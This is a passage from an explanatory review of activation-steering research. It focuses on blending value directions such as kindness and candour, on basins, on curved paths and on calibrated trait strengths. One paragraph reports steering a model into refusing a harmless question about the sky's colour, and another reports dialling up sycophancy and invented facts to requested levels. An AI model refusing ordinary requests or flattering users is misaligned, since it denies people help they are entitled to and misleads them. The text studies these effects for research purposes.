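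The effect varies with the model and the layer. Inserting the blend after the seventh layer gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, 2026).

The experiment is a limited guide to value descriptions because it changes only one token position. The earlier positions still hold the first passage, so when the two passages are unrelated, even w = 1 doesn't fully reproduce the second. Similarly, a developer who blended only the last token of "protect people's feelings" would leave "protect people's" intact, and the model could still use it when writing the review.

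### How a steady change can look like a switch

A model's behaviour can switch suddenly even without a plateau. Suppose a review of the short story opens with either criticism or praise, and that the logit for criticism exceeds the logit for praise by k(w − 0.5). This lead grows by the same amount with every step in w. With two options, softmax gives

probability of criticism = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(w − 0.5)))

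The result is an S-shaped curve, and k sets its steepness:

| w | Probability if k = 4 | Probability if k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | under 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.88 | over 0.999 |

Moving w from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88 if k is 20, but only from 0.40 to 0.60 if k is 4. k is larger when each description makes one opening much more likely than the other. Under kindness alone, praise is about 7 times as likely as criticism if k is 4, and about 22,000 times as likely if k is 20. Clear, forceful value descriptions should therefore produce sharper switches than vague ones.

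The steepest slope of this curve is k/4. Marro and colleagues' average of 6.2 for blended nouns would correspond to a k of about 25, so the steeper column is fairly realistic.

A developer can partly correct for the S-shape by relabelling the dial. With k at 20, the chance of criticism is 30% when w is about 0.458 and 70% when w is about 0.542, so the useful settings take up less than a tenth of the range.

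Softmax doesn't explain the plateaus, because Janiak and colleagues found them in the output before that step. The difference between the logits of the two most likely words also jumped. The switch can therefore happen in the model's layers, and softmax can sharpen it further.

### Where plateaus come from

In 2025 experiments on GPT-2 Large, each extra layer between the blend and the point of measurement made the plateaus flatter and the boundary sharper. Holding every layer's feed-forward updates at their average over all values of w removed the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention updates made little difference. Blending in a later layer should therefore give a more gradual change, but it also leaves the model fewer layers to process the mixture.

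One explanation for plateaus is error correction. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions overlap slightly, and each active feature adds a little noise to the others. The network would then need to filter out small disturbances while still responding to real features. A mixture of two features is only partly aligned with either one, so it should have to be stronger than a pure feature to produce a response.

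Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction in six models by pushing the activations of ordinary text towards concepts such as wealth, gender or a particular language. They fitted an exponent p to the results. The model favours the pure directions over mixtures if p is above 2, but not if p is 2. The median p was about 2.3 for directions built from pairs of contrasting prompts and about 2.0 for random ones.

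That handicap is fairly small. Their formula implies that an even mixture of two equally effective directions needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either needs alone. This is about 1.05 when p is 2.3, and it could never exceed 1.41. A strong enough mixture can also work, as when the directions for poverty and for female characters together produced a story about a homeless woman. The researchers add that plateaus might reflect a more general robustness, or a tendency for later layers to move unusual activations back towards ones that ordinary text produces, rather than error correction.

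### Basins for refusal and for languages

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found more evidence in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that layers pull activations towards familiar regions. They moved activations along a circle instead of a straight line, which kept their length constant, and measured how much the output changed with each small turn. Activations from real text lay in "basins", where the output changed little, separated by barriers where it changed rapidly. Artificial activations with similar overall statistics usually shared a basin with each other. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with scores between 0.94 and 0.996, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

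As the artificial activations passed through more layers, the model processed them more like real ones. This may explain how a model can write fluent text from a blend, even though nearly all blends match no possible prompt. The later layers would draw the blend towards something familiar. But if they draw the midpoint into the kindness basin, the developer gets ordinary kindness instead of a blend.

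Llama 3 8B Instruct had neighbouring basins for refusing and complying. In one experiment, Finlayson and colleagues asked it why the sky is blue and moved only the activations for the first token of its reply into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the activations for later tokens fell into that basin without further steering. This fits the idea that a review's first words can determine its tone.

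They also found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek text, and used them to improve steering. For each token, they chose the steering strength that put the activation at the lowest point of the Chinese basin. On general web text, the model then produced a Chinese token 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. It produced a token from another language 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2%. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the basins affect what the model writes.

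The aim there was to get away from the boundary, since few people want text halfway between English and Chinese. But someone blending kindness and candour wants to stop partway. If the two values have neighbouring basins with no third basin between them, the midpoint will be near the barrier, where small differences between stories could make the review either kind or candid. If tact has its own basin, the model might write tactful reviews for any w between, say, 0.4 and 0.6.

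Pierucci and colleagues count a stable region as one sign that a midpoint is meaningful inside the model, so a plateau in the middle would be encouraging. The circle method can be used to look for one. So far, researchers have used it for refusal and languages but not for a pair of values with a recognizable compromise.

### Straight and curved paths between weekdays

The result of blending also depends on the path between the two states. The activations that ordinary text produces seem to lie near a curved surface called the activation manifold. A straight line between two points on a curved surface usually leaves it, just as a straight line from London to Sydney runs through the Earth's core.

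Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of path in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded its activations at layer 28. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, giving one point per day, and fitted a smooth curve through the seven points. Days of the week and months formed loops, while letters of the alphabet and people's ages formed open curves.

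The choice of path matters if, for example, the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is then 78% of the way from the circle to its centre. It is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the circle's radius from every day, so it isn't close to any of them. The midpoint of the curved path is on the circle, between Tuesday and Wednesday.

The researchers moved along each path in 50 steps and averaged the outputs over 16 questions. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, probability jumped between days that aren't next to each other. Near the middle of these paths, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

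They also measured how far the outputs strayed from what the model produces without interference. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is

−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

which is 0 when they are identical. Suppose the model, when the answer is Wednesday, normally gives Wednesday a probability of 0.8 and Tuesday and Thursday 0.1 each. A blend that gives Tuesday and Thursday 0.5 each has the right average day, but its distance from the normal output is about 0.80. The measure can therefore detect a blend that only looks intermediate on average.

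At each step, Wurgaft and colleagues took the distance to the nearest natural output, then added up these distances along the path. Lower scores are better:

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved path's scores were lower by a factor of about 2.8 on average. The researchers also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs pass naturally from one answer to the next. For weekdays, the path they found matched the fitted curve with a score of 0.77 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. These matches make it less likely that the curve is just a product of the fitting method.

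Another of their experiments has two dimensions, so it is relevant to a developer who wants to raise candour without lowering kindness. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long list of words from a random walk across it. The model learned from the list which words were neighbours. The researchers could move the model's predictions up or down the grid with little sideways change when they used a curved surface fitted to the activations, but straight paths again produced jumps.

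All these tasks have a known layout and one-word answers. Wurgaft and colleagues note that more abstract concepts, such as refusal and sycophancy, remain untested and may show up in the outputs in subtler ways.

### Fitting a curve without knowing the order

Wurgaft and colleagues had to specify which activations belonged to which day and whether the days formed a loop. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, tried to do without that information. They trained a small network to place two activations close together when the model's answers were similar and far apart when they were not, then used the learned distances to find a path. The method still needed a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekdays, but not their order.

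On the same four tasks, its outputs were 12 times as natural as the earlier methods' for weekdays and 2.4 times as natural for months, but less natural for letters and ages. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because their method replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation while the others changed only a 64-dimensional part of it. The weekday result also comes from only 49 distinct questions, each paraphrased many times.

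A review of a short story has no obvious list of answers. A developer could use a list of possible ratings, from "terrible" to "excellent", but the method would then learn a path between good and bad verdicts, while a kind review and a candid one can express the same verdict differently.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied curved steering to traits closer to values. The method converts an activation into a set of curved coordinates, moves it in a straight line there, and converts it back. Results varied widely across the two models tested, both with fewer than 4 billion parameters. On the smaller one, Llama 3.2 1B, curved steering raised the probability of choosing power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. But it raised a 100-point rudeness score by only 26 points, compared with 86 for straight steering. On Phi-3.5-mini,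 curved steering did better on rudeness, with 100 points against 61.

These figures measure how far each method can push a model, so a method that could turn rudeness fully on but not stop halfway would score very well. The mixed results do suggest that a curve suited to one trait or model may not suit another.

### Blending two thousand personas

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) ran the test closest to blending kindness with candour. They wrote or collected about 2,000 descriptions of people, a quarter of them literary characters, and used each as a prompt. The models then answered 40 questions in character. One question describes a friend who has put their savings into a fundamentally flawed business plan and wants an opinion on it, which is almost the same problem as the weak short story.

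For each persona, the researchers averaged the activations over the 40 answers and subtracted the averages for a prompt with no persona, which gave one point. They linked each point to its nearest neighbours, found the shortest route between two personas through these links, and smoothed it into a curve. They then added ten points from the curve, one at a time, to a model's activations as it wrote, and did the same for the straight line between the two personas.

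They measured coherence by how similar a model's replies were to each other across 20 turns of dialogue at the same point on the path. Their measure of steady movement asked how often each of five personality scores moved in the right direction from one point to the next. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Pairs of personas | Path | Coherence | Steady movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most curved quarter | Straight | 0.58 | 0.52 |
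| Most curved quarter | Curved | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Flattest quarter | Straight | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Flattest quarter | Curved | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The curved path helped considerably where the route was most curved and made little difference where it was nearly flat. The pattern was much the same in two other models. If scores moved up and down at random, the measure of steady movement would be about 0.5, so the straight path was hardly better than chance on the most curved pairs. Even on the curved path, about three in ten steps failed to move a score in the right direction.

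One pair, a paediatrician who avoids conflict and a trial lawyer who thrives on it, is close to kindness and candour. The question was how they would respond if a colleague criticized their work in a meeting. Halfway along the straight path, the model wrote "I would both appreciate and challenge the criticism" and then argued for both positions. Halfway along the curved path, it calmly accepted the valid points and asked for a follow-up meeting to present its evidence. This reply is a real compromise with one consistent plan. However, this pair is among the 10% with the most curved paths, so the example may overstate how well the method works.

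Coherence is a weak measure of a good midpoint. A model would score very high if it gave the same bland reply to everything, or if it contradicted itself in the same way every time. The measure also doesn't compare the replies with any intended compromise.

The coherence figures also seem inconsistent. In a separate breakdown of the most curved pairs, coherence fell from 0.72 at the endpoints to 0.66 at the midpoint of the curved path and 0.43 at the midpoint of the straight one. All the breakdown's figures for points between the ends of the curved path are below 0.72, yet 0.72 is the average reported for such points in Llama. The breakdown may combine all three models, which would roughly reconcile the two sets of numbers.

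Three psychology students rated how natural the personas seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings agree with the main result. For the most curved pairs, curved paths averaged 3.91 and straight paths 3.18. For the flattest pairs, the averages were 3.72 and 3.65.

All three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaging each persona into one point also hides how its behaviour varies with the situation. For example, a critic who is gentle with children and blunt with professionals would be represented as moderately blunt with everyone.

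The simplest method in the comparison follows the chain of neighbouring personas without smoothing it into a curve. On the most curved pairs in Llama, it scored 0.67 for coherence, so most of the gain over the straight line came from passing through personas the researchers had already described. A developer who found a suitable persona in the middle of the chain could simply use its description as a prompt.

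### What a curve between two values would need

Anyone can list the days between Monday and Thursday, but there is no such list of what lies between kindness and candour. The choice of intermediate changes the shape of the path, as the scored replies to the short story show. Suppose the model stores candour and kindness as two coordinates. The reassuring falsehood is at (0, 10) and the blunt verdict is at (10, 0), so the straight midpoint is (5, 5). A path between them has to bend outward to pass through the tactful truth at (7, 7), but inward to pass through clumsy tact at (4, 4).

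Both curves connect the same two endpoints, so the endpoints can't show which curve is better. The developer has to supply examples of intermediate behaviour, and those examples determine the midpoint. If most of them are vague reviews that avoid mentioning the plot, the curve will probably lead to more vague reviews, however natural they sound.

Xu and colleagues collected many descriptions and let the method find a route, which avoids having to put the examples in order. But the shortest route from kindness to candour might pass through polite evasion or indifference to the story, so the developer would still have to read the reviews along the way.

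This makes the method somewhat circular, because a developer who can already get tactful reviews as examples may not need a curve to produce them. The curve could still be useful for settings between the examples, such as a review slightly more candid than the tactful one. To test this, the developer could collect reviews at several levels of candour, including some that mention the plot briefly and some that discuss it at length. They could fit the curve without one of the middle levels, then have the model write from the point where that level should be. If the new reviews resemble the ones left out, the curve has predicted an intermediate behaviour that the developer didn't give it.

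## Moving along a direction between two values

A developer needs examples of the behaviour in between to fit a curve between kindness and candour, but can find a straight direction using only some replies that show a value and some that don't. The developer can then add that direction to the activations of any prompt. The usefulness of the points along it depends on what the direction represents and on how far apart the two values are inside the model.

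### Extracting a value direction

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, used the most common method. They had a model answer 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, and a second model sorted the answers into those that expressed a given value and those that didn't. For each answer, the researchers averaged the activations at one layer over all its tokens. They then averaged the results within each group and subtracted:

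direction = average with the value − average without it

If each review were represented by only two numbers, and candid reviews averaged (5, 1) while other reviews averaged (2, 2), the candour direction would be the difference, (3, −1). Topic and length vary from one answer to the next, so their effects mostly cancel over thousands of answers.

They cancel only if both groups cover the same topics equally often. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for texts that express the value "security" and texts that don't. Of the 25 most frequent words in the security texts, 22, including "digital" and "financial", were not among the 25 most frequent in the other texts. A direction built from these texts would partly represent the topics of computers and money. The researchers then had GPT-4o write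 a counterpart to each security text, in which the characters act against the value but the scenario and sentence structure stay the same. The number of unmatched words fell to 8, mostly relevant ones such as "safe" and "secure". A developer extracting candour could likewise collect a candid and an evasive review of each story.

These directions mostly compare a value with its absence, so a blend needs two of them. If k is the direction for kindness and c the direction for candour, the developer adds

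(1 − w)k + wc

to the model's activations, usually after multiplying it by a strength. How much of a push remains at the midpoint depends on the angle between k and c.

### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values makes a prediction about such angles. It arranges ten values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, tradition, conformity, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Neighbouring values are compatible, and values on opposite sides conflict. Schwartz (2022) describes the conflicts between power and universalism and between tradition and hedonism as near-universal.

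Suppose a model stored the ten values as directions of equal length, evenly spaced around a perfect circle. Neighbours would be 36° apart. As with blended embeddings, the midpoint shrinks to the cosine of half the angle:

| Pair | Angle | Length of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement and power | 36° | 0.95 |
| Benevolence and self-direction | 72° | 0.81 |
| Benevolence and stimulation | 108° | 0.59 |
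| Tradition and hedonism | 144° | 0.31 |
| Power and universalism | 180° | 0 |

The midpoint of two neighbouring values keeps 95% of their length and pushes the model towards both. For opposite values, the two pushes cancel completely and the midpoint is a list of zeros. Adding it leaves the model behaving as it would without steering, rather than compromising between the two values. As w rises from 0 to 1, the developer would first reduce the push towards universalism to zero, then increase the push towards power.

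Rescaling the midpoint to the original length doesn't help with exact opposites, because their midpoint is a list of zeros, which has no direction. At 170°, the developer could rescale, but would have to multiply the midpoint by about 11.5, which would also magnify any error in the two directions.

Kindness and candour aren't among the ten values, but a finer version of the circle has 20 values, spaced 18° apart. Candour is closest to "objectivity", the pursuit of truth and an unbiased view. Kindness could be "caring", which is 72° from objectivity, or "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting people and is 126° away. The midpoint with objectivity would keep 81% of its length for caring and 45% for interpersonal conformity. "Protect people's feelings" is probably closer to interpersonal conformity, so a developer might get a stronger midpoint by using "care about the writer"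 instead.

### How closely models match the circle

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether directions taken from language models form this circle. They assembled about 26,000 examples covering the 20 values, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and a neutral answer. They extracted a direction for each value, subtracted the average of all 20 from each, and measured the similarity of each of the 190 pairs. They calculated the Spearman correlation between these similarities and the ones the circle predicts.

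They compared seven steering methods. Four build a direction from the difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of answer. The other three search for any change to the activations that makes the model prefer the value-aligned answer. The table gives the correlations for Qwen3.5 9B before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The last column shows, for the model before tuning, the percentage-point increase in how often it chose the value-aligned answer from two options.

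| Method | Correlation before tuning | Correlation after tuning | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (ordinary activations) | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| Averaged difference | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| Difference in sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Rotation towards the value | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| Path in small steps | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| Vector trained on answers | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
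| Vector trained on preferences | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| Simulated training step | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |

The trained vectors steered this model almost as well as most of the others, but their arrangement barely resembled the circle. Many directions can make a model choose the right answer, and nothing in training favors the one the model uses for the value. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, three of the four difference-based methods also had a much larger steering effect, 18 to 20 points compared with 6 to 8 for the trained vectors.

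People wrote most of the value-aligned answers and a language model wrote the neutral ones, so the directions could partly have reflected who wrote the text. But the gap between the two kinds of method remained after a model paraphrased all the questions and answers.

Even the best correlation, 0.51, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the rankings. A perfect match would be surprising, since people's questionnaire answers only approximately form a circle. The correlation rose with model size, from 0.25 for a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 for one with 9 billion, both using averaged differences. Instruction tuning roughly halved the correlation, and nearly all the models developers give to users are instruction-tuned. The angles in the circle example are therefore a rough guide at best, and a developer should measure the angle between their own two directions.

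Abootorabi and colleagues also steered models towards each value and measured the effect on the other 19. With the difference-based methods, the effect tended to fall with distance around the circle. On a scale where 1 means the effect falls steadily with distance, these methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83 on Qwen and between 0.43 and 0.99 on Llama. The trained vectors scored between 0.08 and 0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama, where the effect tended to be higher for opposing values than for neighbouring ones.

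These scores don't quite establish Abootorabi and colleagues' conclusion that good directions suppress opposing values, because the researchers first subtracted the average effect of each steering direction and the average gain of each target value. If steering towards benevolence raised universalism by 8 points and power by 2, and the average was 5, power would count as 3 points below average even though it had gone up. Similarly, steering a model towards candour could lower its kindness less than the circle suggests, or not at all.

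### What all the directions have in common

Jin and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B stored some opposing values in similar directions, including security and self-direction, which are exactly opposite when the values are spaced evenly around a circle. They interpret this as a conflict between the model's understanding of values and people's.

Another possible explanation is that all the directions share a component, which Abootorabi and colleagues removed by subtracting the average. Suppose the directions for two opposing values are (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, so they look fairly alike. Subtracting the average, (2, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. The midpoint of the original directions is also (2, 0). It is almost as long as either of them, but it contains only their shared component, so nothing in it distinguishes one value from the other.

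Han and colleagues found what could be part of this shared component. They extracted each value's direction twice, once from answers to ordinary questions and once from answers to the same questions with an added instruction to prioritize the value. The directions for expressing a value by default and on request partly overlapped. The researchers isolated this overlap for each of the ten values, and the overlaps were arranged much like Schwartz's circle, while the differences between the two versions were not.

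To see what each version contributes, they removed its overlap with the other and steered with the remainder. They measured the change in a questionnaire score on a six-point scale and in a judge's score of free-form answers on a ten-point scale, averaged over ten values and five languages:

| Direction | Questionnaire | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Default, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
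| Requested | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Requested, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Without the overlap, the requested direction kept most of its effect on the questionnaire, while the default direction lost most of its own. In free-form answers, both lost about half. The requested direction's apparent advantage may therefore have more to do with filling in questionnaires than with writing.

Subtracting the default direction from the requested one gave fairly similar vectors for all ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Steering along their average made a model better at following unrelated instructions, such as which grammatical gender to use in a translation. A direction extracted from replies to "be candid" therefore probably reflects some general tendency to follow the prompt.

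If the kindness direction k and the candour direction c contain the same amount of obedience, the blend (1 − w)k + wc contains that amount at every weight w, including the midpoint. The difference c − k contains no obedience, because the equal amounts cancel. A developer who has both directions can therefore start from the kindness prompt and add a multiple of c − k without adding anything the two directions share.

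The source of the direction also affects the writing. Steering with default directions produced more varied replies than steering with requested ones. For achievement, frequent words included "work" and "project" with default directions, and "achievement" and "goals" with requested ones. A direction from requested candour might lead a model to write "honestly" and "frankly" more often without saying more about the plot.

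### Pushing only as far as necessary

Adding the same vector to every activation pushes a review that is already candid as hard as an evasive one. Jin and colleagues' method, ConVA, adjusts the strength of the push at each token. It uses a trained classifier that calculates a score s from an activation and converts it, with 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), into an estimated probability that the text expresses a value. The value direction is the one in which s rises fastest.

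The developer sets a minimum probability, and the method applies the smallest push that reaches it. For a probability of 0.9, an activation's score has to be at least about 2.2. If the score is −1, the push has to raise it by 3.2, and if it is already 3, the method does nothing. A separate model switches the method on only when the user's prompt concerns values. The average score on four subjects of a knowledge test fell from 0.476 to 0.272 without this check, and to 0.455 with it.

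Three people rated replies from Llama 2 7B. They judged that the model prioritized the chosen value in 79% to 87% of cases with ConVA, 47% to 52% with an averaged difference, and 30% to 43% when it was instructed to play someone with that value. They rated at least 99% of the ConVA replies as fluent, compared with about 86% for the averaged difference. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models probably follow written instructions better, so ConVA's advantage over prompting may be smaller now.

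The minimum probability doesn't measure how candid the text is. A probability of 0.5 means the classifier rates "candid" and "not candid" as equally likely. A mildly critical review could produce that result, but so could an activation unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Jin and colleagues evaluated one value at a time and report that it remains difficult to get a model to follow specific weights for several values.

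### One axis for many conflicts

All these directions come from texts that do or don't express a single value. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) instead starts from requests in which two values conflict. In one, a user asks for a glowing five-star review of a cousin's new cafe but hasn't been there, so a helpful answer would be dishonest.

The study used 379 requests, written to cover 16 pairs of values from a set of ten. In the main experiments, the model answered each request under a priority clause and under its reverse. For example, one clause puts preventing harm ahead of giving a complete answer, and its reverse swaps the two. Another language model, Kimi K2.6, scored from 0 to 100 how well each reply preserved each value in the pair. Subtracting one value's score from the other's gives a margin between −100 and 100.

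For each pair of values, the researchers fitted a direction that predicts this margin from the model's activations. They then looked for a single axis that captures as much as possible of what these directions have in common, and gave each value a number on it, called a loading. The predicted margin between two values is

(loading of the first − loading of the second) × the reply's position on the axis

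Suppose honesty's loading is 0.4 higher than helpfulness's, and privacy's is 0.6 higher than helpfulness's. Privacy's loading is then 0.2 higher than honesty's, so the method can predict which replies favour privacy over honesty, even without a scored example of that conflict.

Che and Wu tested this by leaving out one pair at a time and predicting which of its replies broke the priority clause. They measured how often the method correctly ranked a reply that broke the clause against one that kept it, so guessing would score 0.5. Average scores for five models ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. The predictions used activations from the whole reply, so they were made after the model had already broken or kept the clause.

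For steering, they used Qwen2.5 7B with no priority clause in the prompt. They moved every activation to a fixed position along a direction, first towards one value and then towards the other, and measured how far the average margin moved between the two. This differs from adding a vector, because activations that start in different places all end up at the same position. The average swings over eight pairs were:

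| Direction | Swing |
|---|---|
| Composed from other pairs | 42.8 |
| Fitted to the pair itself | 59.0 |
| Random | 3.2 |

The composed direction had almost three quarters of the effect of the fitted one, without using any scored replies for the pair. But for each pair, it is the axis shared by the other 15 pairs, and the loadings determine only which way to steer along it. Steering with a direction fitted to a different pair also moved the margin by more than 10 points in 86% of cases. The model seems to have one broad axis, with protective values such as privacy and harmlessness on one side and helpfulness and the user's autonomy on the other. A developer who steers along it to make a model more honest will probably also make it more protective of privacy and less willing to do what the user asked.

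### The middle of the dial

Che and Wu also varied the steering dose, using directions fitted to each of ten pairs. A dose of 0.30 places the activation at a distance along the direction equal to 30% of a typical activation's length. Positive doses moved the margin towards the preferred value, and negative doses moved it away. Stronger doses also reduced coherence, which averaged 91 out of 100 without steering. It stayed at 78 or above for positive and negative doses up to 0.40, but not at 0.45. With random directions at 0.40, it stayed between 88 and 90, so the loss comes mainly from the direction rather than the size of the dose.

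The trend held among replies that scored at least 85 for coherence, so garbled text doesn't explain the change in margin. But the reported doses are 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 in each direction, plus no steering. The only result between −0.30 and 0.30, where a developer would look for a compromise, is therefore from the unsteered model.

The margin would also be a poor guide there. In the scored short-story example, the tactful truth and clumsy tact both have a margin of zero, so steering to that margin could produce either. A developer would need the two separate scores to tell which.

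Che and Wu left near ties, with margins under 15 points, out of the prediction test. Near ties made up about a fifth of the replies for the original ten pairs, but more than half of the Qwen2.5 models' replies for six pairs in which both values were protective. The method is also weakest on those six pairs. Privacy appeared in only one of the original ten pairs, and the loadings calculated from those ten put honesty above privacy, while the directions fitted to actual replies put it below. The calculation gave the wrong order in 88% of random resamples of the requests for Qwen2.5 14B and 85% for Mistral 7B.

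Adding the six protective pairs improved the order of honesty and privacy, but more data can't fix every case. In two models, the direction for fairness against privacy was almost perpendicular to the shared axis, so you can't tell much about this conflict from any position on that axis. A second axis might capture it, but adding one helped little on the five pairs the researchers tested.

Kindness versus candour looks like another conflict between protective values. The most similar pair in the study is honesty and wellbeing, although Che and Wu define wellbeing as a person's long-term good, not their feelings. Even with its own fitted direction, that pair had the smallest swing of the ten, 14.9 points, compared with 85.7 for privacy and autonomy. A developer may therefore find kindness and candour harder to separate than candour and helpfulness.

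### From steering strength to a requested score

A developer who sets a dose of 0.30 or a multiplier of 4 chooses how hard to push the model, but can't tell from that number how candid the reply will be. The same strength can have a large effect on one model and almost none on another, because models differ in the length of their activations, their usual behaviour and how their later layers respond. In *Persona Dosing*, reaching a score of 40 out of 100 for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) required a strength of 0.38 on Llama 3.1 8B, 1.11 on Qwen3 8B and 0.30 on Gemma 3 4B.

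The method replaces the fixed vector with a small network that reads a description of the trait and moves the activations in three steps. Its way of calibrating strength would also work with an ordinary steering vector. At each of 13 strengths, a judge model scored ten replies to each of ten questions. The researchers fitted a curve to the scores that never falls as the strength rises, then used it to find the strength that should produce a requested score. If a strength of 0.5 gives an average score of 30 and 0.75 gives 50, a request for a score of 40 uses a strength of 0.625.

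For sycophancy on Qwen, requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced average scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 on ten new questions, while coherence stayed around 90. Across seven traits, the average error was between 4.7 and 6.2 points, depending on the model. That is accurate enough to tell neighbouring requests apart on average, but some errors were much larger. For example, a request for 80 on "hallucinating" (inventing facts) produced 61 on Qwen.

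The averages also leave out requests that the calibration curve couldn't reach. Of 28 requests per model, it could reach 22 on Llama, 20 on Qwen and 14 on Gemma. On each model, it could reach only one of the four optimism requests. The method can only strengthen a trait, so it can't reach a score below the model's usual level. A developer who asked an already kind model for a kindness score of 20 would have the same problem.

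Each curve also applies to only one version of the model. When the researchers trained the Qwen model further, the strength needed for a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. A developer who updates a model will therefore probably need to repeat the calibration.

The accuracy applies to averages, not to individual replies. After further training of the Llama network, requests for sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 gave averages of 10, 38, 61 and 78. For one question, about whether smartphones have made people worse at coping with boredom, the paper prints a single reply at each setting, and these scored 15, 83, 86 and 84. The model went from mild politeness to full agreement between the first two settings and then hardly changed. One reply per setting can't show how common such jumps are, but an average of 38 doesn't mean that each reply is moderately sycophantic.

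Calibrating a blend of kindness and candour would also require measuring two scores at each value of w. Suppose the developer wants a candour score of 60 and the curve gives w = 0.45. The reviews will then average about 60 for candour, but that value of w also determines their kindness score, which could be 70 or 30. To choose both scores, the developer needs a separate strength for each direction.

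## Adding several value or trait directions together

Suppose a developer wants reviews that average 60 for candour and 70 for kindness. They can give each direction its own strength and add

αk + βc

to the model's activations, where k is the kindness direction, c is the candour direction, and α and β are the strengths. Finding the right strengths is easy only if the directions are compositional, meaning that the developer can predict the effect of both together from the effect of each alone.

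In the simplest case, the effects add up. If k alone raises kindness by 20 points and lowers candour by 5, and c alone raises candour by 30 and lowers kindness by 10, the two together should raise kindness by 10 and candour by 25. If the effects don't combine predictably, the developer has to test the combinations directly. With ten settings per direction, two directions have 100 combinations and four have 10,000.

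### Adding traits and blending values

Most research on combining directions aims to strengthen several traits at once. For example, adding "formal" to "concise" is meant to produce more of both, and a reply can easily be both, so the sum succeeds if both scores rise. Someone who blends kindness with candour instead expects to give up some of one for the other, at least where a kind reply and a candid one would use different words, so the blend succeeds if the reply is a reasonable compromise.

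The arithmetic is almost the same, though. The midpoint, (k + c)/2, points in the same direction as k + c and is half as long. If the sum produces nonsense or only one of the two traits, that's a bad sign for the midpoint, although a weaker push may do less damage. Success with "formal" and "concise" is weaker evidence about the midpoint, because those two traits don't require a compromise.

An informal experiment from 2023, *Activation adding experiments with FLAN-T5*, produced both good and bad mixtures. It used small models, each trained for one task, and added the activations from one question to those from another. One model described how people would feel after winning a poetry competition or breaking a leg. When the two sets of activations were added at equal strength, the answer combined the pain of the injury with triumph at getting through something hard. When the broken-leg activations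 were ten times as strong, the triumph disappeared.

Another model listed the ingredients of a ham sandwich and a cheese sandwich. When the two were blended at equal strength, the list included bread, lettuce, tomato and condiments, but neither ham nor cheese. A blend of a kind review and a candid one could fail the same way, keeping what they share, such as a plot summary, but losing both the praise and the criticism. These are single examples without scores, so they don't show which outcome is more common.

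### Cancelling, amplifying and dominating

The angle between two directions affects how much of each remains in the sum. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured these angles for five conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B. "Concise" and "expert" had a cosine similarity of −0.45, so they partly opposed each other. "Casual" and "empathetic" overlapped, with a similarity of 0.46.

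If two directions have length 1 and cosine similarity s, their sum has length √(2 + 2s). The push along either direction, measured by the sum's dot product with that direction, is 1 + s, compared with 1 when the direction is added alone.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Length of sum | Push along each direction |
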